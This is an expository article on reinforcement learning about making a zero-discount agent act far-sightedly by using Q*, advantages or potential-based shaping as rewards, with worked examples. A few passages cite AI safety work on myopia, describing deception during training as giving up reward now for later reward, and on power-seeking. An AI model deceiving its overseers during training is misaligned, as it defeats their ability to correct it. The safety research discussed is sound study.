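# Folding Long-Run Value into Per-Step Reward: When a Greedy Agent Matches a Far-Sighted One

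## Discounting, greedy choice and the idea of a short-sighted agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act over a sequence of steps. Each action usually brings some immediate reward and changes the situation in which the agent chooses next. A good choice therefore depends on how much later rewards count relative to the immediate one, which is set by a number called the discount factor. A discount factor of 1 counts every reward in full, however late it arrives, while a factor of 0 counts only the reward for the current action.

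An agent with a discount factor of 0 maximizes only its next reward, but it can still act exactly as a far-sighted agent would. This is possible because a designer can choose each reward so that it already includes the long-run value of the action it rewards.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each state, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) that give the chance of landing in state s' after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s,a) for that action (the average, if the reward is random), and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018, chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*) treat this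 condition as a restriction on the state, not on the decision process, because a state has to include everything about the past that matters for the future.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may assign one action to each state, or it may give each action a probability in each state. Some MDPs run forever, while others end in a terminal state, after which every reward is zero.

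One example is an MDP with two states, Start and Later, and a terminal state. The agent begins in Start, where it can Take, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the process, or Invest, which gives a reward of 0 and leads to Later. In Later it can Collect, which gives a reward of 3 and ends the process, or Wait, which gives a reward of 0 and leaves the agent in Later. Nothing is random, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

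### The discount factor

The agent tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with each reward multiplied by γ once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The reward for the current action, r₀, has weight 1 whatever γ is, and the weights on later rewards shrink geometrically. Most of the theory relies on the recursive form of this sum, in which the return from now equals the current reward plus γ times the return from the next step. In the example, Take gives a return of 1, while Invest followed by Collect gives 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A single Wait between Invest and Collect multiplies the return by another 0.9, reducing it to 2.43.

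*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), an overview that shares the textbook's title, gives two reasons for discounting. The first, a technical one, is that an endless sum of discounted rewards stays finite when γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The second is that discounting favors reaching a goal sooner. When γ is 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17.

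Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. An agent with γ = 0.9 then acts as if it had about ten steps left, and an agent with γ = 0 acts as if the current step were certain to be its last.

### Optimal values and the Bellman equation

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return of an agent that starts in that state and follows the policy. The optimal value V*(s) is the largest value that any policy achieves from s. The optimal action value Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking a in s, whether or not a is a sensible thing to do there, and acting optimally afterwards. The difference between them is the optimal advantage:

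A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

An action's advantage under an arbitrary policy can be positive, because the action may be better than what the policy would have done. No action improves on an optimal policy, so A* is zero for a best action and negative for any worse one.

Two equations, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, tie these quantities together:

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V*(s')

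V*(s) = the largest Q*(s,a) over all actions a

The sum runs over the possible next states s'. An action is worth its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, and a state is worth as much as its best action. The definition of V* involves an endless future, but only one step appears explicitly in the equations because V*(s') accounts for all later rewards.

The example is easiest to solve backwards from the end. Collect gives a reward of 3 and ends the process, so Q*(Later, Collect) is 3. Wait gives no reward and leads back to Later, so it is worth 0.9 × V*(Later). Since this is less than V*(Later), Wait cannot be the best action there. V*(Later) is therefore 3, and Wait is worth 2.7. In Start, Take is worth 1 and Invest is worth 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so V*(Start) is 2.7.

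| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q* | A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Take | 1 | end | 1 | −1.7 |
| Start | Invest | 0 | Later | 2.7 | 0 |
| Later | Collect | 3 | end | 3 | 0 |
| Later | Wait | 0 | Later | 2.7 | −0.3 |

Invest and Wait have the same Q* because each gives no reward and puts the agent in Later at the next step. But Invest is the best action in Start, while Wait is a small mistake in Later, and only the advantage column shows this difference.

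A greedy policy picks the action with the highest immediate score in every state. With Q* as the score, the greedy policy in the example chooses Invest and then Collect, which is optimal. Greedy choice on Q* is optimal in general, and *Dynamic Programming* (2024) proves this for a wider class of MDPs, in which the discount factor may vary from state to state. Under a condition on the discounting, V* is the only solution of the Bellman equation, at least one optimal policy exists, and a policy is optimal if and only if it is greedy for V*. A policy is greedy for V* if in each state it maximizes Q*, the reward plus the discounted optimal value of the next state. A far-sighted agent can therefore choose greedily once Q* has been computed.

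Without discounting (γ = 1), the equation for Later becomes V(Later) = max(3, V(Later)), which any value of 3 or more satisfies. Collect and Wait would also both have a Q* of 3, and an agent that always broke the tie in favor of Wait would never collect anything. A discount factor of 0.9 removes both problems.

Larger MDPs need an algorithm, commonly value iteration, which starts from a guess for every state's value and repeatedly replaces each guess with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. As Murphy notes, each sweep through the states multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. If every guess starts at zero, the first sweep in the example gives Start a value of 1 and Later a value of 3, because it counts only immediate rewards. The second sweep raises Start to 2.7 because it uses Later's value of 3, discounted by one step, and further sweeps change nothing. With γ = 0,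 future rewards would not count, so the first sweep would give the final values.

### A discount factor of zero

Setting γ to 0 removes the second term of the Bellman equation for Q*, leaving Q*(s,a) = R(s,a), so each action is scored by its immediate reward alone. With the original rewards, the agent in Start chooses Take, which gives 1, over Invest, which gives 0, and the process ends. At γ = 0.9, Invest is worth 2.7. The short-sighted agent would choose correctly in Later and collect the 3, but it never gets there from Start. An agent prefers Invest only if 3γ exceeds 1, which requires γ to be above one third.

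A zero discount factor can also leave an agent with no preference between moves. Murphy describes a column of five cells in which both end cells are terminal and the only reward is a 1 for entering the bottom one. With γ = 0, the step into the bottom cell has a Q* of 1 and every other move has a Q* of 0, so an agent two cells away has no reason to go down instead of up. With γ = 0.9, the downward moves from the three middle cells have Q* values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, from top to bottom, and the agent prefers to go down from each of them.

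It is natural, then, to define short-sightedness by this number. Sutton and Barto call an agent with γ = 0 "myopic", and Murphy calls it completely myopic. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on AI safety, Xu and Hubinger use the term "time-limited myopic" for agents with a time discount rate of zero, and treat them as one instance of a broader class of myopic agents. (The word "rate" can mislead here. To an economist a discount rate of zero means that the future counts in full, whereas in this literature the phrase means γ = 0.)

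Xu and Hubinger's test case is a button that gives the agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. If each episode counts as one step, a reward-maximizing agent with γ = 0 presses the button and one with γ above 0.1 does not. They would like agents that reliably press it, because deception during training can be viewed as giving up reward now for reward later.

Even with the original reward, a myopic agent loses nothing if its actions affect only the immediate reward and not later states. As Sutton and Barto point out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, maximizing each reward separately then also maximizes the return. Agents with γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 therefore behave the same way in these problems, even though only the first is myopic by definition. Choosing which advertisement to show on a web page is often modeled this way.

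Whether γ can usefully be set to 0 depends on the form of the reward. Some papers attach rewards to states alone, so the agent receives R(s) for being in s regardless of its action. Setting γ to 0 would then make every policy optimal, because no action affects the current reward. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), therefore uses the limit as γ shrinks towards 0. This limit differs slightly from looking one step ahead. In one of the thesis's examples, two routes both lead to a next state with reward 1, but the first then leads to another state with reward 1 and the second to a state with reward 0. An agent that looks only at the next state is indifferent between them, but the first route is better for any γ above 0, however small. With rewards of the form R(s,a), as in the Start/Later example, γ can be exactly 0 because the current reward can depend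 on the action.

The more serious difficulty is that the definition of an MDP doesn't restrict what R(s,a) may contain. Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward the result they want, not the way to achieve it. A chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for capturing pieces, or it may learn to capture pieces and lose. This is good advice, but the definition doesn't require designers to follow it. A designer who knows or can estimate how an action will turn out can write that estimate into the reward for the action, and then we can infer very little from γ = 0 about how far-sighted the resulting behavior is. Google DeepMind's training method *MONA* (2025) relies on this deliberately, "combining short-sighted optimization with far-sighted reward". Xu and Hubinger acknowledge a more extreme version in *Open Problems with Myopia*, which is that for any sequence of actions, there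 is some myopic utility function that fits it. In 2019 and 2020, AI safety researchers were arguing over whether training of this kind makes agents safer.

Lowering γ without changing the rewards can change which action is best. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019), Naik and colleagues describe an MDP where the only real choice is between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 after five steps. Small discount factors favor the first option and large ones the second. They conclude that for algorithms that act greedily on estimated action values, the discount factor is part of the problem and not just a setting of the algorithm. An agent whose γ drops to 0 therefore needs a new reward to keep behaving as before. A folded reward is a per-step reward that already includes the long-run value of the action. The zero-discount reformulation of a problem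 keeps the original states, actions and transitions but uses a folded reward and γ = 0.

Earlier work partly answers how much such a change of reward can preserve. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives a way to change a state-based reward so that exactly the same policies are optimal under any new discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. The new reward for a state is its old optimal value minus the new discount factor times the highest expected old optimal value one step later. As the new discount factor approaches 0, the subtracted term vanishes and the reward becomes the old optimal value. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the result to greedy policies by showing that every set of policies that is optimal for some state-based reward and discount factor is also the set of greedy policies for some other reward. But the thesis also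 includes an example in which adjusting the reward for a new discount factor preserves the optimal set but changes the order of the policies below it.

The discounted problem and its zero-discount reformulation can therefore have the same best actions, but that does not by itself make them agree on anything else. What else do they share, and what does the reformulation lose?

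## Using optimal action values as the reward

The simplest folded reward is the optimal action value itself. The designer pays the agent Q*(s,a) for taking action a in state s and sets the discount factor to 0:

new reward = Q*(s,a), new γ = 0

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto describe Q* as making the long-run return "locally and immediately available" for each state and action. They explain that an agent that knows only V* has to look one step ahead, which requires the transition probabilities, while an agent that knows Q* only has to compare the action values for its current state. Storing Q* takes a larger table, with an entry for every state-action pair instead of one for every state.

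### Why the optimal policies stay the same

In the new problem, a policy π that chooses action a with probability π(a|s) has the value Σ π(a|s) Q*(s,a) in state s. This average cannot exceed V*(s), the largest Q* in that state, and it equals V*(s) only if π never chooses an action with a lower Q*. The optimal policies of the new problem are therefore those that are greedy for Q* in every state. It remains to show that these are exactly the optimal policies of the original problem.

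Suppose first that π is greedy for Q* in every state. Every action it takes then has Q*(s,a) = V*(s), so the Bellman equation gives

V*(s) = E[r₀ + γV*(s₁)]

where E is the expected value under π, r₀ is the original reward for the first action and s₁ is the next state. The same equation holds at s₁, so we can substitute it for V*(s₁), then do the same at s₂, and so on. After n substitutions,

V*(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁] + γⁿE[V*(sₙ)]

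If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the last term shrinks to zero as n grows, leaving only the expected return of π. This return therefore equals V*(s), so π is optimal.

Now suppose that π is optimal in every state of the original problem. After taking an action a in state s and reaching s', the agent continues with π, which has value V*(s'). The expected return from taking a is therefore R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V*(s'), which is Q*(s,a). Because π is optimal, the average of Q*(s,a) over the actions π may choose, weighted by their probabilities, is V*(s). V*(s) is also the maximum of Q*(s,a) over all actions. An average can equal the maximum only if every action with positive probability attains it, so π is greedy for Q*.

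*Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (2026) includes a short version of this proof for deterministic policies, which assign a single action to each state. The first half of the proof requires γ < 1. Without discounting, Wait ties with Collect in Later, and if the agent always waits, the last term in the expansion stays at 3 as n grows.

With γ = 0.9, the new rewards in the example are 1 for Take, 2.7 for Invest, 3 for Collect and 2.7 for Wait. Like the far-sighted agent, an agent with a discount factor of 0 chooses Invest in Start, because 2.7 exceeds 1, and Collect in Later, because 3 exceeds 2.7. The new rewards also preserve ties. If the original γ is 1/3, Invest is worth 1/3 × 3 = 1, the same as Take, so either action, or any random choice between them, is optimal in Start. The new rewards for Take and Invest are then both 1, so the greedy agent can choose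 either.

The requirement that the policy be greedy in every state is easy to overlook. In the original problem, a policy that goes to Later gets the best return from Start only if it also chooses well in Later. In the new problem, every policy that chooses Invest has a return of 2.7 from Start, including one that then waits forever. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) warn in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that if a learning algorithm with a discount factor of 0 optimizes only the return from the initial state, it may learn how to act only there. The algorithm must also find good actions in every state the agent goes on to visit. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates a value for every action in every state, meets this requirement.

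### Which other scores would work

The proof uses the size of Q* only to find the best actions in each state. With γ = 0, any score f(s,a) therefore gives the same optimal policies if, in every state, the actions with the highest f are the actions with the highest Q*. This condition is also necessary. If the two sets of best actions differ in even one state, some policy is optimal in one problem and not in the other. (A designer who wants just one optimal policy, and doesn't mind losing the others, can break ties in the score.)

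One family of suitable scores is

f(s,a) = c(s) Q*(s,a) + d(s)

where c(s) is any positive number and d(s) any number at all. Both can change from state to state. For example, dividing the scores in Start by 10 gives 0.1 for Take and 0.27 for Invest, and adding 100 to the scores in Later gives 103 for Collect and 102.7 for Wait. Later now looks vastly more rewarding than Start, but an agent with γ = 0 never compares rewards in different states, so it behaves as before. A score of 1 for each best action and 0 for every other action would also do.

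These scores make the zero-discount agent's problem easy, but they don't make the original problem any easier, since the designer has to find the best actions, at least approximately, before the agent can be rewarded for them. In principle, the designer could find them by solving the Bellman equation, but Sutton and Barto note that backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and that solving the equation for it would take thousands of years on the fastest computers available when they wrote.

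### From action scores back to rewards

It is also possible to start from the scores and construct a far-sighted problem that fits them. Let M(s,a) be any table that assigns a number to each action in each state, and choose any discount factor γ from 0 up to but not including 1. Then M is the optimal action-value function for the reward

R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) − γ max M(s',a')

where the maximum is over the actions a' available in the next state s', and counts as 0 if s' is terminal. This reward depends on the next state as well as on the current state and action.

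The proof is a rearrangement. Averaging the reward over the possible next states and moving the second term to the other side gives

M(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) max M(s',a')

This is the Bellman equation for Q*, with M in place of Q*. When γ is below 1 and the table is finite, the equation has only one solution, so M is the Q* of this reward.

Applying the formula to the table of Q* values from the Start/Later example, with γ = 0.9, recovers the original rewards:

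| Action | M | Next state | Highest M in next state | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 1 | end | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Invest | 2.7 | Later | 3 | 2.7 − 2.7 = 0 |
| Collect | 3 | end | 0 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| Wait | 2.7 | Later | 3 | 2.7 − 2.7 = 0 |

The formula recovers the original rewards only if M is Q* and γ is the original discount factor. A simpler table that scores Invest and Collect at 1 and Take and Wait at 0 has the same best actions, but with γ = 0.9 the formula gives rewards of 0 for Take, 0.1 for Invest, 1 for Collect and −0.9 for Wait. The optimal policy for these rewards is still to invest and then collect, but they define a different problem, in which waiting has a negative reward.

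The reward also depends on the choice of γ. Applying the formula to the Q* table with γ = 0.5 gives Invest and Wait each a reward of 1.2 instead of 0, because 2.7 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.2. An agent with these rewards and a discount factor of 0.5 has the same action values as the original agent. With γ = 0, the subtracted term vanishes and the reward is M. Using Q* as the reward therefore gives one end of a continuous range of problems with identical action values, and that range includes the original problem.

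Since M can be any table, the formula also applies to scores that nobody calculated from a long-run goal. A supervisor's approval of each action, or even a table of random numbers, is the optimal action-value function of some far-sighted problem. This is one reason not to expect a zero discount factor alone to make an agent safe, though we can't predict much about the agent's behavior from this fact alone. The formula is also less convenient outside small tables because it requires the maximum over every action available in the next state, which can be hard to compute when actions vary continuously, as a robot's movements do.

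### What goes wrong if the agent keeps discounting

Both halves of the construction are essential. Suppose that a designer replaces the reward with Q* but leaves the agent's discount factor at 0.9. In Later, Collect now gives a reward of 3 and ends the process. Wait gives 2.7 and leaves the agent in Later, where it can wait again. Waiting forever has a return of

2.7 + 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.9² × 2.7 + … = 2.7/(1 − 0.9) = 27

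The agent therefore never collects. In Start, Invest is worth 2.7 + 0.9 × 27 = 27, against 1 for Take, so the agent goes to Later and stays there. Its return under the original rewards is 0. Even the short-sighted agent with the original rewards did better, because it took the reward of 1.

Even a small discount factor can cause the failure. If the agent retains a discount factor of δ, waiting forever is worth 2.7/(1 − δ), which is more than 3 whenever δ is above 0.1.

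| Retained discount factor δ | Collect now | Wait forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 27 |

An agent that keeps γ = 0.9 counts the future twice. Wait has a Q* of 2.7 only because the agent could collect 3 at the next step, which is worth 0.9 × 3 now. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the immediate reward, so it collects, since 3 is more than 2.7. With γ = 0.9, the agent receives 2.7 for waiting and also counts the discounted value of returning to Later, where it can receive another 2.7 for the same possible 3. It can repeat this indefinitely because the reward for Wait does not depend on whether the agent ever collects.

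Rewards that do arrive are also counted too often. Along a path where every action is optimal, the new reward at each step is the discounted sum of all the original rewards from that step on, so an original reward that arrives n steps from now is included in n + 1 of the new rewards. If the agent keeps the original γ, the total weight on that reward is (n + 1)γⁿ instead of γⁿ. For example, investing and then collecting has a return of 2.7 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.4, which is twice the correct 2.7. With γ = 0.9, the weight rises from 1 for an immediate reward to about 3.87 for a reward eight or nine steps away before falling, so an agent meant to prefer earlier rewards may prefer later ones.

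A similar failure can follow from a much smaller mistake. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study an agent that maximizes its average reward per step in an environment with three states: a common state with reward 0, an instrumental state with reward −1, and a goal state with a large reward M. The agent must pass through the instrumental state to reach the goal, then it returns to the common state and usually remains there for a long time. The best policy is to keep moving towards the goal. Suppose the designer's reward function is correct except that it gives M/20 to the instrumental state, which is valuable only as a route to the goal. If leaving the common state takes long enough, the agent maximizes its average reward under this function by staying in the instrumental state. Its true average reward is then −1, the worst possible.

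Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens in their example whenever the reward function mixes in at least some fixed share of the state's long-run value, however small, provided M is large enough and the common state is slow enough to leave. They work with state values and average rewards, so the result does not transfer directly to Q* and discounted returns. But they trace it to two features that the Start/Later example shares: the state with the high reward is hard to revisit, and a state with a high value but a low reward is easy to revisit. In Start/Later, the agent can collect the 3 only once, but there is no limit on how often it can be about to collect it.

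The remedy is to reduce the discount factor by as much as the reward already covers. Cheng and colleagues do this in a method for speeding up learning. They begin with a heuristic h(s), which is a guess at V*(s), and choose a number λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. The agent's problem then becomes

new reward = R(s,a) + (1 − λ)γ Σ P(s'|s,a) h(s'), new discount factor = λγ

Setting λ = 1 gives the original problem. With λ = 0, the discount factor is 0 and all information about the future comes from the heuristic h. Cheng and colleagues call this a contextual bandit problem, in which the agent sees a state, picks an action and is judged only on the immediate reward. If h = V*, the new reward at λ = 0 is Q*.

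If the heuristic is perfect, the action values are the same at every λ. The next state's value has a weight of (1 − λ)γ in the reward and λγ in the agent's own discounting, which add up to γ. For example, λ = 0.5 lowers the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.45 and raises the reward for Wait from 0 to 0.45 × 3 = 1.35. Waiting once and then collecting is worth 1.35 + 0.45 × 3 = 2.7, as in the original problem. If the designer uses Q* as the reward but the agent keeps its discount factor of 0.9, the weights add up to 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8.

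*Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (2018) reaches the same conclusion for agents that minimize costs. With a perfect table of the future cost from each state, the agent needs to plan only one step ahead, but one step may not be enough if the table contains errors.

Using the optimal advantage, Q*(s,a) − V*(s), as the reward also avoids double counting while keeping discounting. The best reward in every state is then 0, so the agent gains nothing by being in one state rather than another. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) proves that greedy choice is optimal for any reward whose maximum in every state is 0.

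### What the reward has to depend on

Q* scores each action in a state, so a reward that depends only on the current state can't represent it. Such a reward leaves an agent with γ = 0 indifferent between its actions, even if the reward equals the state's optimal value. For example, if the reward for being in Later is V*(Later) = 3, the agent receives 3 whether it collects or waits.

Paying for the next state can work. If the original rewards depend only on the current state, then

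Q*(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V*(s')

The first term is the same for every action, so only the expected value of the next state affects the ranking. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proves that in this setting, the policies that always choose an action with the highest expected V* at the next step are exactly the optimal policies of the original problem.

This requires the agent to look exactly one step ahead. If it instead receives V* for its current state and its discount factor approaches 0, later states can break a tie between two optimal routes. For almost all reward functions, no such tie exists, so the two approaches give the same policies.

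In the Start/Later example, the original rewards depend on actions, and no reward based only on the next state can reproduce the optimal policy. In Start, the agent should prefer going to Later over ending the process, so Later would need a higher reward than the terminal state. In Later, the agent should prefer ending the process over staying, so the terminal state would need the higher reward. Using V* as the next-state reward leads to the right choice in Start but the wrong one in Later, because it assigns 3 to Later and 0 to the terminal state.

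The designer can fix this by adding the original reward for the action to the discounted value of the next state:

new reward = R(s,a) + γV*(s')

Collect then gives 3 + 0 = 3 and Wait gives 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which are their optimal action values. If the transitions are random, this reward varies with the outcome, but its expected value is Q*(s,a). Suppose Invest reaches Later only half the time and otherwise ends the process with no reward. The agent then receives 2.7 or 0 for investing, which averages 1.35 and is still more than the 1 for Take. The designer can calculate each reward after seeing the next state, so this version requires V* but not the transition probabilities. Using Q*(s,a) directly as the reward gives the same average without the noise, but the designer has to know the expected result of the action in advance.

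## Potential-based shaping with the optimal value function

A reward of Q* works only if the agent's discount factor is 0, because an agent with a higher discount factor counts future rewards twice. The optimal advantage A* can serve as a reward without this restriction. It is a special case of potential-based shaping, which adds rewards to a problem without changing which policies are optimal.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

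Shaping means giving an agent extra rewards to guide its learning. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 described building complex behavior in animals from simple steps. A reinforcement learning agent rewarded only at a distant goal may wander for a long time before reaching it, so designers often add rewards for progress.

Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a shaping reward went wrong. They rewarded an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every step has a reward of -1, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward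 then gives 2 and a step back gives -1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this forever. Subtracting an extra 3 for each step back removes the gain.

The general rule behind this correction comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and adds the following term to the reward for each move from s to s':

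F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

In the bicycle problem, the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. Without discounting, the extra rewards around any loop add up to zero.

According to *Reward Shaping*, the operations researcher Evan Porteus established a similar result in 1975 and called it the transformation method. Ng and colleagues later rediscovered it and added a partial converse.

### Why every policy's value shifts by −Φ(s)

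Suppose that an agent starts in s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and so on. The shaping terms add the following to its return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as do γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term. After n steps, all that remains is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first part shrinks to zero as n grows. The shaped return of every endless path from s₀ is therefore its original return minus Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did along the way. Averaging over paths gives, for every policy π,

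new Vπ(s) = old Vπ(s) − Φ(s)

new Qπ(s,a) = old Qπ(s,a) − Φ(s)

The shift depends only on the starting state, so it can't change which policies are optimal. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the optimum in the original problem also falls 0.1 short in the shaped one. Advantages stay the same too, because Q and V both decrease by Φ(s).

Klassen shows that Ng and colleagues' theorem also follows from the Bellman equation. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for Q*, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s') inside the expected value, gives the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q* − Φ as its solution. Neither proof depends on particular transition probabilities, so a designer can choose a potential without knowing how the environment works. A poor choice may slow learning but cannot change which policies are optimal.

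### What happens where an episode ends

When a path ends after N steps, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not shrink to zero, and it depends on where the path ended. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. Entering the first brings no reward, and its potential is 1,000, while entering the second brings a reward of 100, and its potential is 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, minus the potential of the current state, which is the same for both moves. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent wrongly chooses the state with no reward.

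A nonzero potential at even one terminal state can change the agent's choice. Suppose the terminal state in the Start/Later problem has a potential of 20. Before subtracting Φ(Start), the shaped return is 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 for Take and 2.7 + 0.81 × 20 = 18.9 for investing and then collecting. The agent chooses Take because it reaches the high potential one step sooner. With a terminal potential of −4, an agent in Later would wait forever instead of collecting.

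Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to 0 wherever a path stops, including states where the designer cuts a training run short after a fixed number of steps. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that continue past it. The reason for the remedy is easier to see if a terminal state leads back to itself forever, as in *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022). The agent would then keep receiving (γ − 1)Φ(end) at every step, and the discounted sum of these rewards would be −Φ(end), exactly cancelling the leftover term. Stopping the process omits these rewards, so the leftover term remains unless Φ(end) is 0.

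With γ = 1, the proof also requires every policy to reach a terminal state eventually. Otherwise the leftover term may never disappear.

### The converse and its assumption

Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based terms are the only added rewards guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies when the designer knows nothing about the transitions or the original rewards.

In the Start/Later problem, adding 1 to the reward for Collect raises it to 4 and leaves the best actions unchanged. This is not potential-based shaping, because a bonus of 1 for Collect would require Φ(Later) = −1, which would also give Wait a bonus of 0.1. The same addition would change the optimal policy if Take paid 3. Take would be better than Invest before the addition, when Invest is worth 2.7, but not after it raises the value of Invest to 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

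The original proof assumed complete dynamics, meaning that any action might lead from any state to any other. Designers usually know more than this. In a grid of cells, for example, they may not know where the walls are, but they know that the agent can't jump across the grid. Jenner and colleagues prove the converse under a weaker assumption, which they call distinguishing actions. If a state has two possible successors, it must be possible, given what the designer knows, that one action leads to the first and a different action leads to the second. Under this condition, potential-based shaping with a bounded Φ is still the only added reward that preserves the optimal policies for every original reward and every environment consistent with the designer's knowledge.

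None of this restricts a designer working on one known problem. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) characterize all the transformations that preserve a given task's optimal policies, and potential-based shaping is only one kind. Replacing the reward with Q* and setting γ to 0 is another change that works for one problem at a time.

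### Choosing V* as the potential

Φ can be any function, so it can be the optimal value V*, as Ng and colleagues suggested. The expected shaped reward for taking action a in state s is then

R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V*(s') − V*(s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) = A*(s,a)

The first two terms are Q*(s,a) by the Bellman equation. In the Start/Later problem, the calculation is as follows:

| Action | Original reward | 0.9 × V*(next state) | V*(current state) | Shaped reward A* | Q* |
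|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 1 | 0 | 2.7 | −1.7 | 1 |
| Invest | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Collect | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Wait | 0 | 2.7 | 3 | −0.3 | 2.7 |

Every state's optimal value is now V*(s) − V*(s) = 0, so an agent that acts optimally expects the same total shaped reward from every state. The next state can't make up for a bad action in the current one, so the agent gains nothing by looking ahead.

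It follows that the agent's discount factor no longer matters. Knox and colleagues prove this in a more general form in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. Let r be any reward whose maximum in every state is 0, and let the agent have any discount factor δ from 0 to 1. No reward is positive, so no return can be positive. Every state offers at least one action with a reward of 0, so an agent that always picks such an action has a return of exactly 0. The optimal value of every state is therefore 0, and the Bellman equation becomes

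Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + δ × 0 = r(s,a)

The action with the highest immediate reward therefore also has the highest long-run value, for every δ. A policy that sometimes takes a negative-reward action in a state has a negative value there, so it isn't optimal. With r = A*, the actions with a reward of 0 are the best actions in the original problem.

Knox and colleagues mostly assume undiscounted tasks with terminal states, where this last step can fail. Without discounting, Wait ties with Collect, so an agent rewarded with A* can wait forever without lowering its return. The result holds if the original γ is below 1 or if every policy is certain to reach a terminal state.

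In Later, an agent that receives A* as its reward and keeps a discount factor of 0.9 gets −0.3/(1 − 0.9) = −3 for waiting forever and 0 for collecting. The −3 matches the true loss from waiting forever, because the agent forgoes a reward of 3. With Q* as the reward, the same agent would value waiting forever at 27.

An agent with δ = 0 behaves the same way with Q* as with A*, but for any other agent the highest reward in each state must be 0. Adding 0.5 to all four advantages makes the reward for Wait 0.2, so with δ = 0.9 waiting forever is worth 2, against 0.5 for collecting. Subtracting 2 from all four instead makes the agent prefer to end the process immediately, because Take is then worth −3.7, while investing and collecting is worth −2 − 0.9 × 2 = −3.8. A designer whose scores have shifted in this way can subtract the highest score in each state from every score in that state, which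 restores the maximum of 0 without changing the order of the actions.

### The shaping term keeps the original discount factor

This construction uses two discount factors. The one in γΦ(s') − Φ(s) must be the original problem's discount factor, which is 0.9 in the example. The designer can lower the discount factor that the agent uses only after calculating the shaped reward.

If the designer sets both discount factors to 0, the shaping term becomes −V*(s), which gives Take a reward of 1 − 2.7 = −1.7 and Invest a reward of 0 − 2.7 = −2.7. The agent chooses Take, just as it did with the original rewards. Ng and colleagues' theorem still holds, but it now guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policies of the problem with γ = 0, which are short-sighted. The agent also chooses Take if both discount factors are 0.3, since Invest is better than Take only when the discount factor is above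 one third.

Shaping at γ = 0.9 before lowering δ preserves the optimal policies of the original problem, and choosing Φ = V* ensures that lowering δ preserves them too. With other potentials, shaping still preserves the optimal policies, but lowering δ may not. For example, if Φ is 0 everywhere, shaping changes nothing, so lowering δ makes the agent short-sighted.

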